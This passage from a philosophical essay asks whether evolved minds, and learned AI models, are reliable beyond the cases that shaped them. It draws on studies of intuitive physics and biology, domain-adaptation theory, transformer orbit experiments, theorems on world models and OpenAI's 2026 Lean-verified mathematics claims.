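| See the thing itself | An antelope | No counterpart | Only the hunter can check the inference in this way |

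The steps that hunters and physicists share support Huxley and Liebenberg's claim that people can think scientifically with abilities that selection tested. But the hunter learned which prints belong to which animal by seeing animals and their prints together. Physicists have never seen a particle beside its track, so they learn what makes a track by comparing it with other tracks and measurements, which they interpret using theory.

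The hunter also knows nearly all the large animals in her region, so the right answer is probably among those she considers. Anderson's particle, the positron, was not one that physicists usually considered. Paul Dirac had predicted it in 1931, but Anderson was not trying to test the prediction. Before he added the plate, he and his senior colleague Robert Millikan had attributed such tracks to familiar particles, either electrons moving up or protons moving down. A hunter who made a similar mistake would discover it when she caught up with the animal, but Anderson had to change the experiment to correct his. In 1933, Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini reported many more positron tracks from a cloud chamber in Cambridge.

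The quick correction of mistakes may also have affected which habits of thought were favoured by selection. A tracker who guesses boldly loses little if the next stretch of sand shows that she was wrong, and a lucky guess can save hours. Selection could therefore have made people quick to form explanations and to accept the first one that seems to fit. That would help a physicist think of hypotheses, but it would not make them likely to be true before she tested them.

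Metaphysicians can take some of the same steps, such as proposing an explanation, comparing it with its rivals and rejecting those that lead to contradictions. But rival theories of how a statue relates to its clay predict the same observations, so neither side can say where to look for evidence that would decide between them.

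## How accurate everyday ideas about physics and living things are

A false theory can give good predictions. Sailors used to find their position at sea by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. There is no such sphere, but the method works because it correctly predicts where each star will appear in the sky. A set of ideas is predictively accurate if it tends to produce correct expectations, whereas a true theory also describes what causes the events. Selection acts only on what people do, so in the practical domain it may have favoured accurate predictions without favouring true theories.

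Psychologists have investigated this by testing folk physics and folk biology, the untaught expectations people have about moving objects and living things.

### The sliding block

Many people think that a push gives an object a kind of inner force, which keeps it moving until the force runs out. Medieval philosophers called this force impetus. According to Newton, an object needs nothing to keep it moving, and a block sliding across a floor stops only because friction slows it down. If the block starts at a speed v, it slides a distance

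d = v²/(2μg),

where μ is the friction coefficient, which is lower for more slippery surfaces, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 m/s².

Suppose someone has often pushed blocks at 3 m/s across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The blocks stop after about 0.92 m, and she concludes that a block moving at that speed always runs out of impetus after that distance.

| Surface | Friction coefficient | Her prediction | Actual distance |
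|---|---|---|---|
| Her own floor | 0.5 | 0.92 m | 0.92 m |
| Ice | 0.02 | 0.92 m | About 23 m |
| No friction | 0 | 0.92 m | No limit |

Her rule is accurate on her floor at home, wrong by a factor of 25 on ice, and wrong by an unlimited amount where there is no friction. Her theory is false even though it is about an ordinary object she can see and touch, and she could use it at home for the rest of her life without learning that it is false.

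On ice she would notice a mistake at the first push. She might then learn a separate distance for each surface, which would let her predict well while still believing in impetus. Or she might notice that blocks slide farther on smoother surfaces and ask what would happen on a perfectly smooth one. Galileo reasoned in much this way about balls rolling on slopes. Only the second response corrects the theory, and everyday life doesn't force anyone to make it, because every ordinary floor has some friction.

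The false impetus theory is also fairly close to Newtonian physics. Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues (2021) argue in *Impetus-Like Reasoning as Continuous with Newtonian Physics* that impetus-like ideas are plausibly continuous with Newton's. A block sliding across a floor has momentum (its mass times its velocity), which friction reduces to zero. Someone who says that the floor drains the block's impetus is more or less describing momentum. She goes wrong if she thinks that impetus would fade without friction, or that it could carry an object around a bend.

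### Balls leaving curved tubes

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, tested whether people make the mistake about bends. They showed university students diagrams of curved tubes lying flat and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it shot out. The ball travels straight, in the direction it was moving when it left the tube. About a third to a half of the students, depending on the tube, drew a path that kept curving. Across all their problems, McCloskey and colleagues found striking misconceptions in over half of the students, including many who had taken physics courses.

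Later results vary a good deal. In *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022) report that 214 students who had already studied forces in introductory university courses drew curved paths less often than those in the original experiment. Two other questions about impetus, answered by 644 and 429 students, also produced fewer mistakes than in earlier studies. Better teaching may explain the difference, since all the courses drew on research into how students learn physics, but Robertson and colleagues say they cannot yet tell.

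By contrast, 15 of 24 students (62.5%) drew the wrong path in an experiment by Jennings and Davies (2017), *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*. With so few people, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 43% to 79%. Jennings and Davies put the average error rate in earlier studies at around 36%, and at 49% for people with no formal physics education. The mistake is common, but in many of these experiments most people gave the right answer.

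Accuracy also varies with age. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschool and kindergarten children did as well as the college students, while school-aged children made more mistakes. Children may arrive at the impetus theory while trying to make sense of what they see. The results fit that explanation at least as well as they fit an inherited theory, which could still appear late, as beards do.

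Other principles seem to be more basic. *Early knowledge of object motion* reports evidence that the expectation that objects move continuously is central to adults' everyday physical reasoning. It also describes a principle of solidity, that two objects never occupy the same place at the same time. Both principles are true of the objects people handle, so folk physics contains true general ideas as well as false ones. Selection may help to explain the difference. Our ancestors would have been in danger if they thought a leopard behind a rock could reappear elsewhere without crossing the space between, but they didn't need to know how a ball leaves a spiral tube.

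### Watching and catching

People judge an object's path more accurately when they can see it move. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, asked people to choose the correct path for a ball leaving a curved tube. Some saw the ball moving along the possible paths, while others saw still pictures. Adults chose correctly more often when they saw the motion, though some still wrongly picked a curved path. Telling people to imagine the motion didn't improve their answers to the still pictures.

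Proffitt and Kaiser (1991), in *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays*, describe a similar result for a pendulum whose string breaks at the top of its swing. The weight is motionless at that moment, so it drops straight down. On paper, most people who get this wrong draw a curve that carries the weight forward. When they see an animation of that curve, they recognise that it is impossible.

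Action can be more accurate still. Jennings and Davies built a real spiral tube and asked 22 students to catch a metal ball as it came out. The students were told to wait until the ball had passed a mark, so that they would reach late and fast instead of tracking the ball by eye. They did better than students who drew the path. Another 23 students, who chose among six paths drawn beside the tube, did worst. However, Jennings and Davies counted any curved drawing as wrong but accepted a hand within an inch of the correct path, so the conditions are hard to compare exactly.

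Catching something may not require predicting its path. A baseball fielder can reach a high ball by moving so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line at a constant speed. Jennings and Davies cite a virtual-reality experiment in which fielders caught balls that broke the laws of physics, whose paths they could not have predicted from experience of real balls. Plantinga could use this result because he argues that animals can act successfully without true beliefs. Skilled catching is evidence that selection and practice gave people good control of their movements, but it is weaker evidence about what they believe.

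Familiar examples sometimes help people form correct beliefs, but the benefit may not extend to similar problems. In another experiment that Jennings and Davies describe, people correctly predicted that water would leave a coiled garden hose in a straight line. They still made the wrong prediction about the ball in the tube, although the two problems are essentially the same.

### Simulating what will happen

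In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) suggest that people make good predictions by running rough simulations in their minds, much as a video game calculates where each object will be a moment later. They showed 13 people pictures of 60 ten-block towers and asked them to rate how likely each tower was to fall. They compared the ratings with the results of a computer model that simulated each tower many times. The model shifted the blocks slightly each time, typically by 20% of a block's shorter side, to represent uncertainty about their positions.

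The model's results correlated with people's average ratings at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simulation that used the exact positions of the blocks correlated less well, at 0.64. People were right about whether a tower would fall 66% of the time, which isn't impressive for a yes-or-no question, although many of the towers were harder to judge than most things people see.

Some of these mistakes are what we should expect from someone who reasons well but cannot see the exact positions. Imagine a single stack of ten blocks that is just balanced at each of its nine joints. Suppose a person can be only 90% sure that each joint will hold, and that these probabilities are independent. She should then give the tower a probability of

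0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

of standing. She will probably say that it will fall, and she will be wrong, but she would be right about most towers that look like it.

People's predictions could match the model's without any knowledge of Newton's laws. The program that Battaglia and colleagues used does not explicitly apply the conservation of energy or momentum. It updates the positions of objects over short steps, with rough rules for collisions, which is accurate enough for most everyday purposes. If the mind does something similar, people can predict what a tower will do without any theory of why.

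Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, doubt that simulation explains most physical reasoning. They point out that accuracy can vary greatly between tasks that involve the same physics. In one experiment, people were very inaccurate when they drew the path a pendulum weight would take if its string were cut, but much more accurate when they placed a bucket to catch it. In another, people watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted which of two targets it would hit first. When the layout forced the ball to reach one target first, they answered much sooner than the simulation model predicted, presumably because they reasoned from the layout.

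Davis and Marcus also describe a problem about two glasses of the same height, one narrow and one wide, filled to the same level. Which one must you tilt further before the water pours out? Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong, but people who imagined tilting them did much better. The answer is the narrow glass. As long as water still covers the bottom, it starts to pour when the angle of tilt θ satisfies

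tan θ = h/r,

where h is the distance from the water to the rim and r is the radius of the glass. If h is 2 cm, a glass with a radius of 2 cm pours at 45 degrees, and one with a radius of 4 cm pours at about 27 degrees. The same person can therefore have a false belief about the glasses and an ability that would give her the right answer.

Researchers disagree about how people predict physical events. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that noisy simulations often match people's predictions, but that a set of sufficiently general rules might match them equally well. On either account, people can predict correctly without knowing the underlying physical laws.

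### Wheels, bolts and water

Watching some ordinary objects move does not help people judge their motion accurately. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, conclude that animation gives people accurate intuitions only when a single dimension of information matters. For a falling stone, people need only follow the position of its centre. But a rolling wheel's acceleration also depends on how its mass is distributed. If a solid disc and a thin hoop roll down the same slope, the disc accelerates a third faster, whatever their sizes and weights. Proffitt and Kaiser report that most people thought the distribution of mass made no difference.

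They also asked what happens to the water level in a tank when someone takes a heavy bolt out of a toy boat and drops it into the water. The level falls, because the bolt displaces its own weight of water when it is in the boat but only its own volume of water, which is much less, when it is at the bottom of the tank. Most people said that the level would stay the same, although the students answered nearly all the questions that involved only weight or only volume correctly.

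*Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding*, a review of research on how the mind represents the physical world, describes people's predictions of movement as "nearly optimal for most purposes". This is plausible for purposes such as avoiding a falling branch, but it overstates how well people understand moving objects in general, including cases that had little bearing on our ancestors' survival, such as racing wheels or the level of water in a tank.

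### Living things

Folk biology also mixes useful predictions with false theory. Vlerick and Broadbent note that people can often predict how an unfamiliar animal will behave, or whether a plant is edible, from its resemblance to species they know. People also tend to assume that the members of a species share a hidden nature, or essence, that makes them what they are. In experiments published in 1989, the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look like a skunk. Younger children tended to say it had become a skunk, while older ones said it was still a raccoon.

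The older children's idea leads to better predictions, since this animal's young will look like raccoons. But evolutionary biologists explain species without essences. The members of a species vary, and when some variations spread, the species changes. Belief in fixed essences still gives correct predictions in everyday life because species usually change slowly. If the average size of a species increases by 0.01% in each generation, the difference after ten generations is 0.1%, which nobody would notice, but after 10,000 generations the animals are about 2.7 times as large. A farmer who thinks that species never change will almost never be wrong about his own animals, just as the person with the blocks is never wrong about her own floor.

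People also explain the features of living things by their purposes. This works well for hearts and eyes, which natural selection shaped for what they do, but people apply it much more widely. For example, they may say that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe, although selection did not favour trees for helping animals.

### What education changes

Learning the correct theory does not remove the old intuition. In *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions* (2012), the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 college students to judge, as quickly as possible, whether 200 statements were true or false. The statements were about ten subjects, including astronomy, mechanics and evolution. Students were slower and less accurate when the scientific answer was counterintuitive. For example, it is intuitive that the Moon goes around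 the Earth, but not that the Earth goes around the Sun. The delay suggests that something is competing with the right answer, but it doesn't show that the student still believes the wrong one.

Experts show similar effects. Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill reported in 2009 that even biology professors took longer to classify plants as living things than to classify animals. In 2013 Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations, either quickly or in their own time. Under time pressure, the scientists accepted more unwarranted explanations in terms of purpose, such as the one about trees and oxygen, while remaining accurate on control questions. They accepted fewer of these explanations than students and members of the public did, but a second experiment found no difference between scientists and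 humanities scholars. This suggests that long education in general reduces the mistake and that training in science adds little.

Proffitt and Kaiser gave their questions about wheels to 20 high school physics teachers. When the teachers had to rely on immediate intuition, they did no better than students with no special training. With time and something to write on, they could solve the problems. Proffitt and Kaiser conclude that people who learn physics acquire a separate, formal way of understanding the same events rather than rebuilding their common sense.

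The teachers' success supports Vlerick and Broadbent's view that people have an evolved ability to override their intuitions. Vlerick and Broadbent draw on Peter Carruthers's proposal that the mind has two systems of reasoning, one fast and unconscious, the other slower, conscious and reliant on inner speech. But slow thinking alone is not enough, since medieval philosophers thought carefully about impetus and did not reach Newton's theory. The teachers could correct themselves because they had learned equations that earlier physicists had tested. People can therefore detect and override false intuitions about motion, but someone who relies only on her own reflection may never find out which intuitions need correcting.

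### Why the results do not extend to metaphysics

Psychologists could mark these answers because physicists and biologists already knew the correct ones. No one has a comparable list of correct answers in metaphysics, so no one can measure how often metaphysical intuitions are wrong. Assuming that these intuitions are wrong as often as intuitions about curved tubes would be another case of domain-switching. The experiments do add to the evidence that a false belief can seem obvious, even when it is about something as familiar as wheels.

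Some metaphysical arguments use principles that work well in everyday life, such as the principle that two material objects cannot be in the same place at once. People have good evidence for it from things such as stones and cups, which push each other aside. But a statue and the clay it is made of could never collide, so this evidence doesn't show whether the principle applies to them.

The results about purpose are also limited as evidence for naturalism. Kelemen and her colleagues counted it as a mistake to say that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. They were right if the statement is about biology, but a theist may mean that God intended trees to do this, and the experiment did not test whether he did. A naturalist can suggest that the appeal of such explanations helps explain belief in a creator, but she still needs a separate argument that the belief is false.

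## Learned models inside and outside the range they were trained on

Researchers choose which cases a machine-learning model learns from, so they can then test it on different ones. They can't rerun human evolution to test in a comparable way how well a mind handles questions that played no part in natural selection.

To train a model, developers give it examples and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on them. The training distribution is the range and frequency of these examples. Training resembles natural selection in that both respond only to errors on cases that come up. If a spam filter never receives messages in a certain language during training, then training won't correct how it would sort them, just as selection didn't correct any mistakes our ancestors made about whether numbers exist. A distribution shift is a difference between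 the cases that shaped a system and those it now encounters.

### What a good record guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much a low error rate on old cases guarantees about new ones. One of their examples is a filter that learns from the email of one group of users and then has to sort the email of someone new. For any rule that sorts cases into two classes, they proved that

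error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½d + λ.

The divergence d measures how different the old cases are from the new ones. It is twice the largest gap, for any two rules the learner could have adopted, between how often they disagree with each other on the old cases and how often they disagree on the new ones. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new cases that any one of these rules achieves.

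On a new case, the learned rule can be wrong only if the best joint rule is wrong or the two rules disagree. They can disagree more often on new cases than on old ones, but by at most half of d. On old cases, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up proves the bound.

Suppose that a filter is wrong about 5% of the old messages, that half the divergence is 0.40, and that the best joint rule is wrong about 2% of the old messages and 3% of the new ones. Then the filter's error on new messages is at most

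0.05 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.50.

The bound allows an error as high as a coin toss would give, so the filter's good record no longer guarantees anything useful. But the filter may still work. If it disagrees with the best joint rule on only 1% of the new messages, its error on them is at most 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. The bound is much higher because it allows for the worst pair of rules, which may be unrelated to the rule the filter learned.

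If the new cases are unlike anything in the old set, half the divergence can be as high as 1, and the bound rules nothing out. Metaphysical questions may be that unlike the problems our ancestors faced. This supports Crisp's claim that the reliability of abstract metaphysics is inscrutable given naturalism, but not Plantinga's claim that it is low.

Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the divergence without knowing any correct answers, by training a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The better this classifier does, the greater the divergence. Estimating λ, however, requires correct answers to some of the new cases, which a new email user can supply by marking a few messages as spam. Metaphysics has no agreed set of correct answers, so even if a question about statues closely resembled a question about cups, we would have to assume that one way of thinking suits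 both.

Correct answers to new cases also help the learner directly. Suppose that it minimises a weighted error, which gives weight α to errors on new cases and 1 − α to errors on old ones. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this weighted error differs from the error on new cases by at most

(1 − α)(½d + λ).

With the figures above, that is 0.45 if the learner uses only old cases and 0.045 if α is 0.9. But a learner with only a few marked messages has a poor estimate of its error on new ones, so giving those few messages so much weight may do harm. Still, experiments help scientists in roughly the same way. They supply answers from the new domain, so its distance from the old one matters less.

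The theorem covers only questions with two answers, and it weights all errors equally, even though missing a predator reduces an animal's fitness more than a false alarm does.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also succeed on new cases without having learned what produces them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. The transformer then predicted where planets would go next in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

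Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravity in its original training. They trained it further to predict the force on a planet, using 1% of the forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they trained it on force strengths from about 9,000 simulated systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance.

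The task was possible. The same search program found Newton's law all five times when it was used with a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities and looked up the most similar known cases.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how prediction can succeed without such a law. Vafa and colleagues trained several models on game records, and nearly all the moves the models predicted were legal. When they trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The model had kept the distinctions that affected the next move and lost others. Similarly, people with a mistaken belief in impetus can still judge well how blocks slide on their own floor.

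However, training on Othello helped a transformer with a related task, even though the model did not have a complete representation of the board. It learned to identify which colour had more tiles with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text includes a great deal of physics. For each of five solar systems, they gave the model 450 positions of a planet and the force strengths at ten of them, then asked for the other force strengths without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Such models can state Newton's law on request, so having the law in its training text does not ensure that a model applies it to unlabelled data. However, the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced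 all three.

### Fitting ellipses and calculating forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed for reasons that are easy to fix. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn from the data which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. Without an accurate map of positions, it could not work out the distances it needed to work out gravity.

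Liu and colleagues gave their own model ordinary numbers for coordinates, and added random noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. In Newton's physics two are enough. If r is the planet's position and a its acceleration, then over a short time Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now.

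When the model could use only two positions, Liu and colleagues could read the force from its internal numbers almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it could use 100, they could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit just as accurately, but the R² for the force fell to about 0.9. With the longer record, the model was in effect fitting an ellipse and continuing the curve, as Kepler did.

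The ellipse-fitting version also predicted better, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. A process that rewarded only accurate prediction of ordinary orbits would therefore have favoured the version with less of Newton's law in it. Selection may have shaped folk physics in the same way.

However, the experiment shows that a learner can arrive at Newtonian quantities without anyone building the law of gravity into it. It needed only a general restriction, that the next moment depends on the immediate past. Humans may naturally have similar restrictions, such as the expectation that objects move continuously, but these did not lead most people to Newton's theory. Liu and colleagues chose a record of two positions because they already knew that theory. They admit that their method finds force in the model only because they knew to look for it, and that the model does not produce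 an equation. They speculate that the version with forces would perform better in situations unlike its training.

### When success requires a model of the world

Vafa and colleagues' model did well on one kind of question. Doing well under many different conditions requires a system to learn more, according to a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff that depends on its surroundings. The agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of that of the best possible policy. If regret stays low across a large enough range of changes to the surroundings, an observer can recover an approximate causal model of those surroundings from the agent's choices. The approximation becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

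A simplified case shows how choices can reveal such a model. A hunter has to go either to the river or to the hill, and her choice does not affect where the herd is. On 80% of days the herd is at the river. Now suppose that, with probability q, a fire drives the herd to the hill wherever it would otherwise have been. The chance of finding it at the river is then 0.8(1 − q), so the hunter should go there as long as

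0.8(1 − q) > 0.5, that is, q < 0.375.

An observer who does not know how often the herd is at the river can vary q and watch when the hunter changes her mind. If she switches at q = 0.375, he can calculate that the herd is normally at the river on 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 80% of days. If she switches a little late, at q = 0.4, he will calculate 83%, and she will have lost very little by her mistake. She could not switch at the right point unless her way of deciding contained this information, though she need not think in percentages.

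The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent's decision must not change the parts of the world that determine its payoff, just as the hunter's decision did not move the herd. The best decision must depend on the state of the world. The agent must do well under every mixture of what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, which change one variable without regard to the values of the others. In the idealised version, the agent also knows which change was made. Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" cases, and the exceptions include causes that affect how widely an outcome varies but not its average.

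Our ancestors did not do well under every such change. Bacteria greatly affected their survival, but they had no accurate model of bacteria, and clear water that carried disease could kill them. Both their failures and their successes fit the theorem, which implies that an agent without a model of some relevant cause will do badly under at least some changes to that cause.

The theorem also doesn't extend to much of metaphysics, because it recovers only the variables that influence the payoff. A hunter gets the same dinner whether the herd consists of animals or only of atoms arranged like animals, so no pattern of choices about where to hunt could reveal which it is. This is the restricted argument's claim about metaphysics in a mathematical setting. The theorem gives a principled reason to expect any creature that copes with enough changes to know the causes that affect its payoff, including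 hidden ones, but no reason to expect it to know anything else.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. It assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of the environment, and that what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. If such an agent has low regret for a sufficiently varied set of goals, including some that take several steps to reach, its policy contains all the information needed to simulate the environment. A sequel, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that observe only part of the environment, which is closer to an animal's situation.

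Neither kind of theorem shows that the agent has a theory in the ordinary sense. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators, and even a policy for acting can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. A baseball fielder who could catch balls under any conditions would have a model of their flight in this sense, but might still explain their motion incorrectly.

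### Mathematics written by a model

Mathematics can test reasoning on subjects that had no bearing on our ancestors' survival. Language models have improved at it very quickly. OpenAI reports in *First Proof submissions* that one of its general-purpose models scored 35 out of 42 points on the problems of the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Claims about unsolved problems were less reliable at that time. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the collection named after Paul Erdős. The model had actually found published solutions that the keeper of the list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

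By 2026 the claims were harder to dismiss, largely because many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program checks each Lean proof and rejects it unless every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results by a version of its Astra model, each with a Lean certificate. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to the proof, a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. The proof came with a Lean version, which The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls the most important part.

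On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, which an unreleased model had produced after the company gave it about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). They included the Unique Games Conjecture, a much-studied claim about which problems computers cannot solve efficiently, even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he was "pretty sure" the proof of the conjecture was right because of its Lean certificate, although apparently no human yet understood it.

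The manuscripts without such certificates are less certain to be correct. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. OpenAI says that its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

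Three withdrawals out of 722 did not establish a low error rate, because specialists had barely started checking the rest. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, found seven of them relevant, and noted that only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. Nobody yet knows the true error rate, but if one in ten of the 58% of main results without Lean proofs is wrong, those errors affect about 6% of all main results.

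OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants it to add the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Without them, no one can say how often the model succeeds on a given kind of problem.

Even a Lean proof needs some human judgement, because Lean checks only what someone has written in it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean could also confirm a proof of the wrong statement if whoever translated the problem into Lean made a mistake.

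In late October OpenAI announced three more results, which outsiders could check to very different degrees. It said that Lean had verified its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports that the company planned to release both the written and the Lean proof. It withheld a 1,147-page proof that the equations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe some of the basic forces, have a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that this proof is correct before releasing it.

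### Whether checking divides success from failure

Number theory and operator algebras are as theoretical as any subject people study, so these results are evidence against the idea that a system is bound to fail on theoretical subjects. The difference between proofs that a program has checked and proofs nobody has read seems to matter much more than the difference between practical and theoretical subjects.

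A strict check can turn an unreliable source into a reliable one. Suppose that each attempt at a proof has only a 1% chance of being right, independently of the others. After 300 attempts, the probability that at least one is right is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If a program accepts every correct proof and no faulty ones, a person can trust whatever it accepts. But if it also accepts 1% of the faulty attempts, and only 1% of all attempts are correct, nearly half of the accepted proofs will be wrong. The same base-rate problem affects tests of scientific theories. It also means that a tired reader who misses one bad argument in a hundred can't reliably filter a source that produces mostly bad arguments.

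Asking another model can be an even weaker check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writing about the October release asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results. ChatGPT's reply called the result "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That may be right, but the reply could have been just as confident if the proof were sound, whereas Lean's verdict depends on the steps of the proof.

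The orbit experiment shows that a model can fail on a question even when its answers are easy to check. Physicists can easily calculate the force on a planet, and Vafa and colleagues did so to mark the model's answers. The model failed because forces had played no part in its original training, and even later training on several thousand systems did not give it a single law. A check improves a system's answers only if it shapes what the system learns or removes wrong answers before anyone relies on them, and a small amount of either may not be enough.

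| Answers | Checks that affected them | Known accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Where a planet will go next | On every training example | Nearly perfect for ordinary orbits |
| The force on that planet | Only in a later round of training | Poor, with no consistent law |
| Theorems with Lean proofs | A program tested every step | The steps are right, but people must compare the formal statement with the original problem |
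| Theorems without Lean proofs | Review by OpenAI and a few specialists | Unknown, with some errors found |
| Theories about statues and clay | None that both sides accept | Unknown |

Knowing that a belief is practical is a rough guide to its reliability, because errors about nearby objects usually get corrected. Knowing that it is theoretical is a worse guide, because some theoretical questions have strict checks and others have none. For example, a model's success on the Navier–Stokes equations is no reason to trust it on free will.

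An examiner testing a model on philosophy would have no answer key, just as psychologists had none for metaphysical intuitions. The examiner could compare the model's answers with those of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey, but a model trained on those philosophers' books could match the most popular view by repeating it. Rewording a question and checking whether the answer changes would be more informative. If one phrasing produced the answer that numbers exist and another the answer that they don't, the model would be unreliable on that question, since both answers could not be right. Consistent answers would not show that the model was right, because it could repeat the same mistake in every phrasing.

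Formal checking can give metaphysicians a little more feedback. In 2013 the computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used theorem-proving programs to examine an argument for the existence of God by the logician Kurt Gödel. The programs confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises in a version by Dana Scott. One of them later detected a contradiction among the premises in Gödel's own manuscript, which no reader had noticed in the decades since he wrote it. Such feedback could correct a metaphysician's mistake, but no program could establish whether Scott's premises are true, and people who reject the argument usually reject a premise.

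### Where the parallel breaks down

OpenAI's models are trained on mathematics. Their developers use huge quantities of text, including textbooks and research papers, and can reward the models for correct answers to theoretical problems whenever a program can check the answer. The new theorems are therefore new cases of a familiar kind, and they don't show that a mind shaped by one set of problems can master a very different set. Our ancestors, by contrast, had no textbooks and were not selected for their ability to prove theorems.

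AI developers have trained models on mathematics, which makes it one of the old cases in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. A teacher does something similar by marking a child's algebra, so the models' success is better evidence about what education can do than about what selection did. It does not challenge the restricted argument's premise that selection never tested anyone's metaphysics. The orbit model is a closer parallel to an ancestral mind because its training contained no science, and it did not find Newton's law.

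The first geometers had no earlier geometry to learn from, and Newton discovered universal gravitation without worked examples of it. Human history is therefore stronger evidence about what evolved minds can discover than anything a model has done after training on those discoveries. But this evidence is about whole communities over many centuries, and the great majority of people who ever lived discovered no physics.

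Selection also differs from training in that it changes genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself. Selection arguably corresponds to the developer's choice of a network and a training method, and training to a person's childhood and schooling. On this view, Liu and colleagues played the part of selection when they limited their model to two past positions, except that they knew which physics they hoped it would learn, whereas selection could favour a way of learning only for its effects on survival. If the environment of early humans changed as often as Sterelny thinks, selection may have favoured people who could learn about unfamiliar causes. Those people would have resembled Richens and Everitt's robust agents more than they resembled a model trained on one kind of orbit.

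Finally, people can interfere with what they study. A child who wonders what holds up a tower of blocks can pull one out, and Anderson put a lead plate in his cloud chamber to find out which way a particle was moving. The orbit model received only the positions of undisturbed planets. On such data, fitting an ellipse works at least as well as calculating a force, and the two methods give clearly different predictions only when something unusual happens, such as a spacecraft firing its engine halfway through an orbit.
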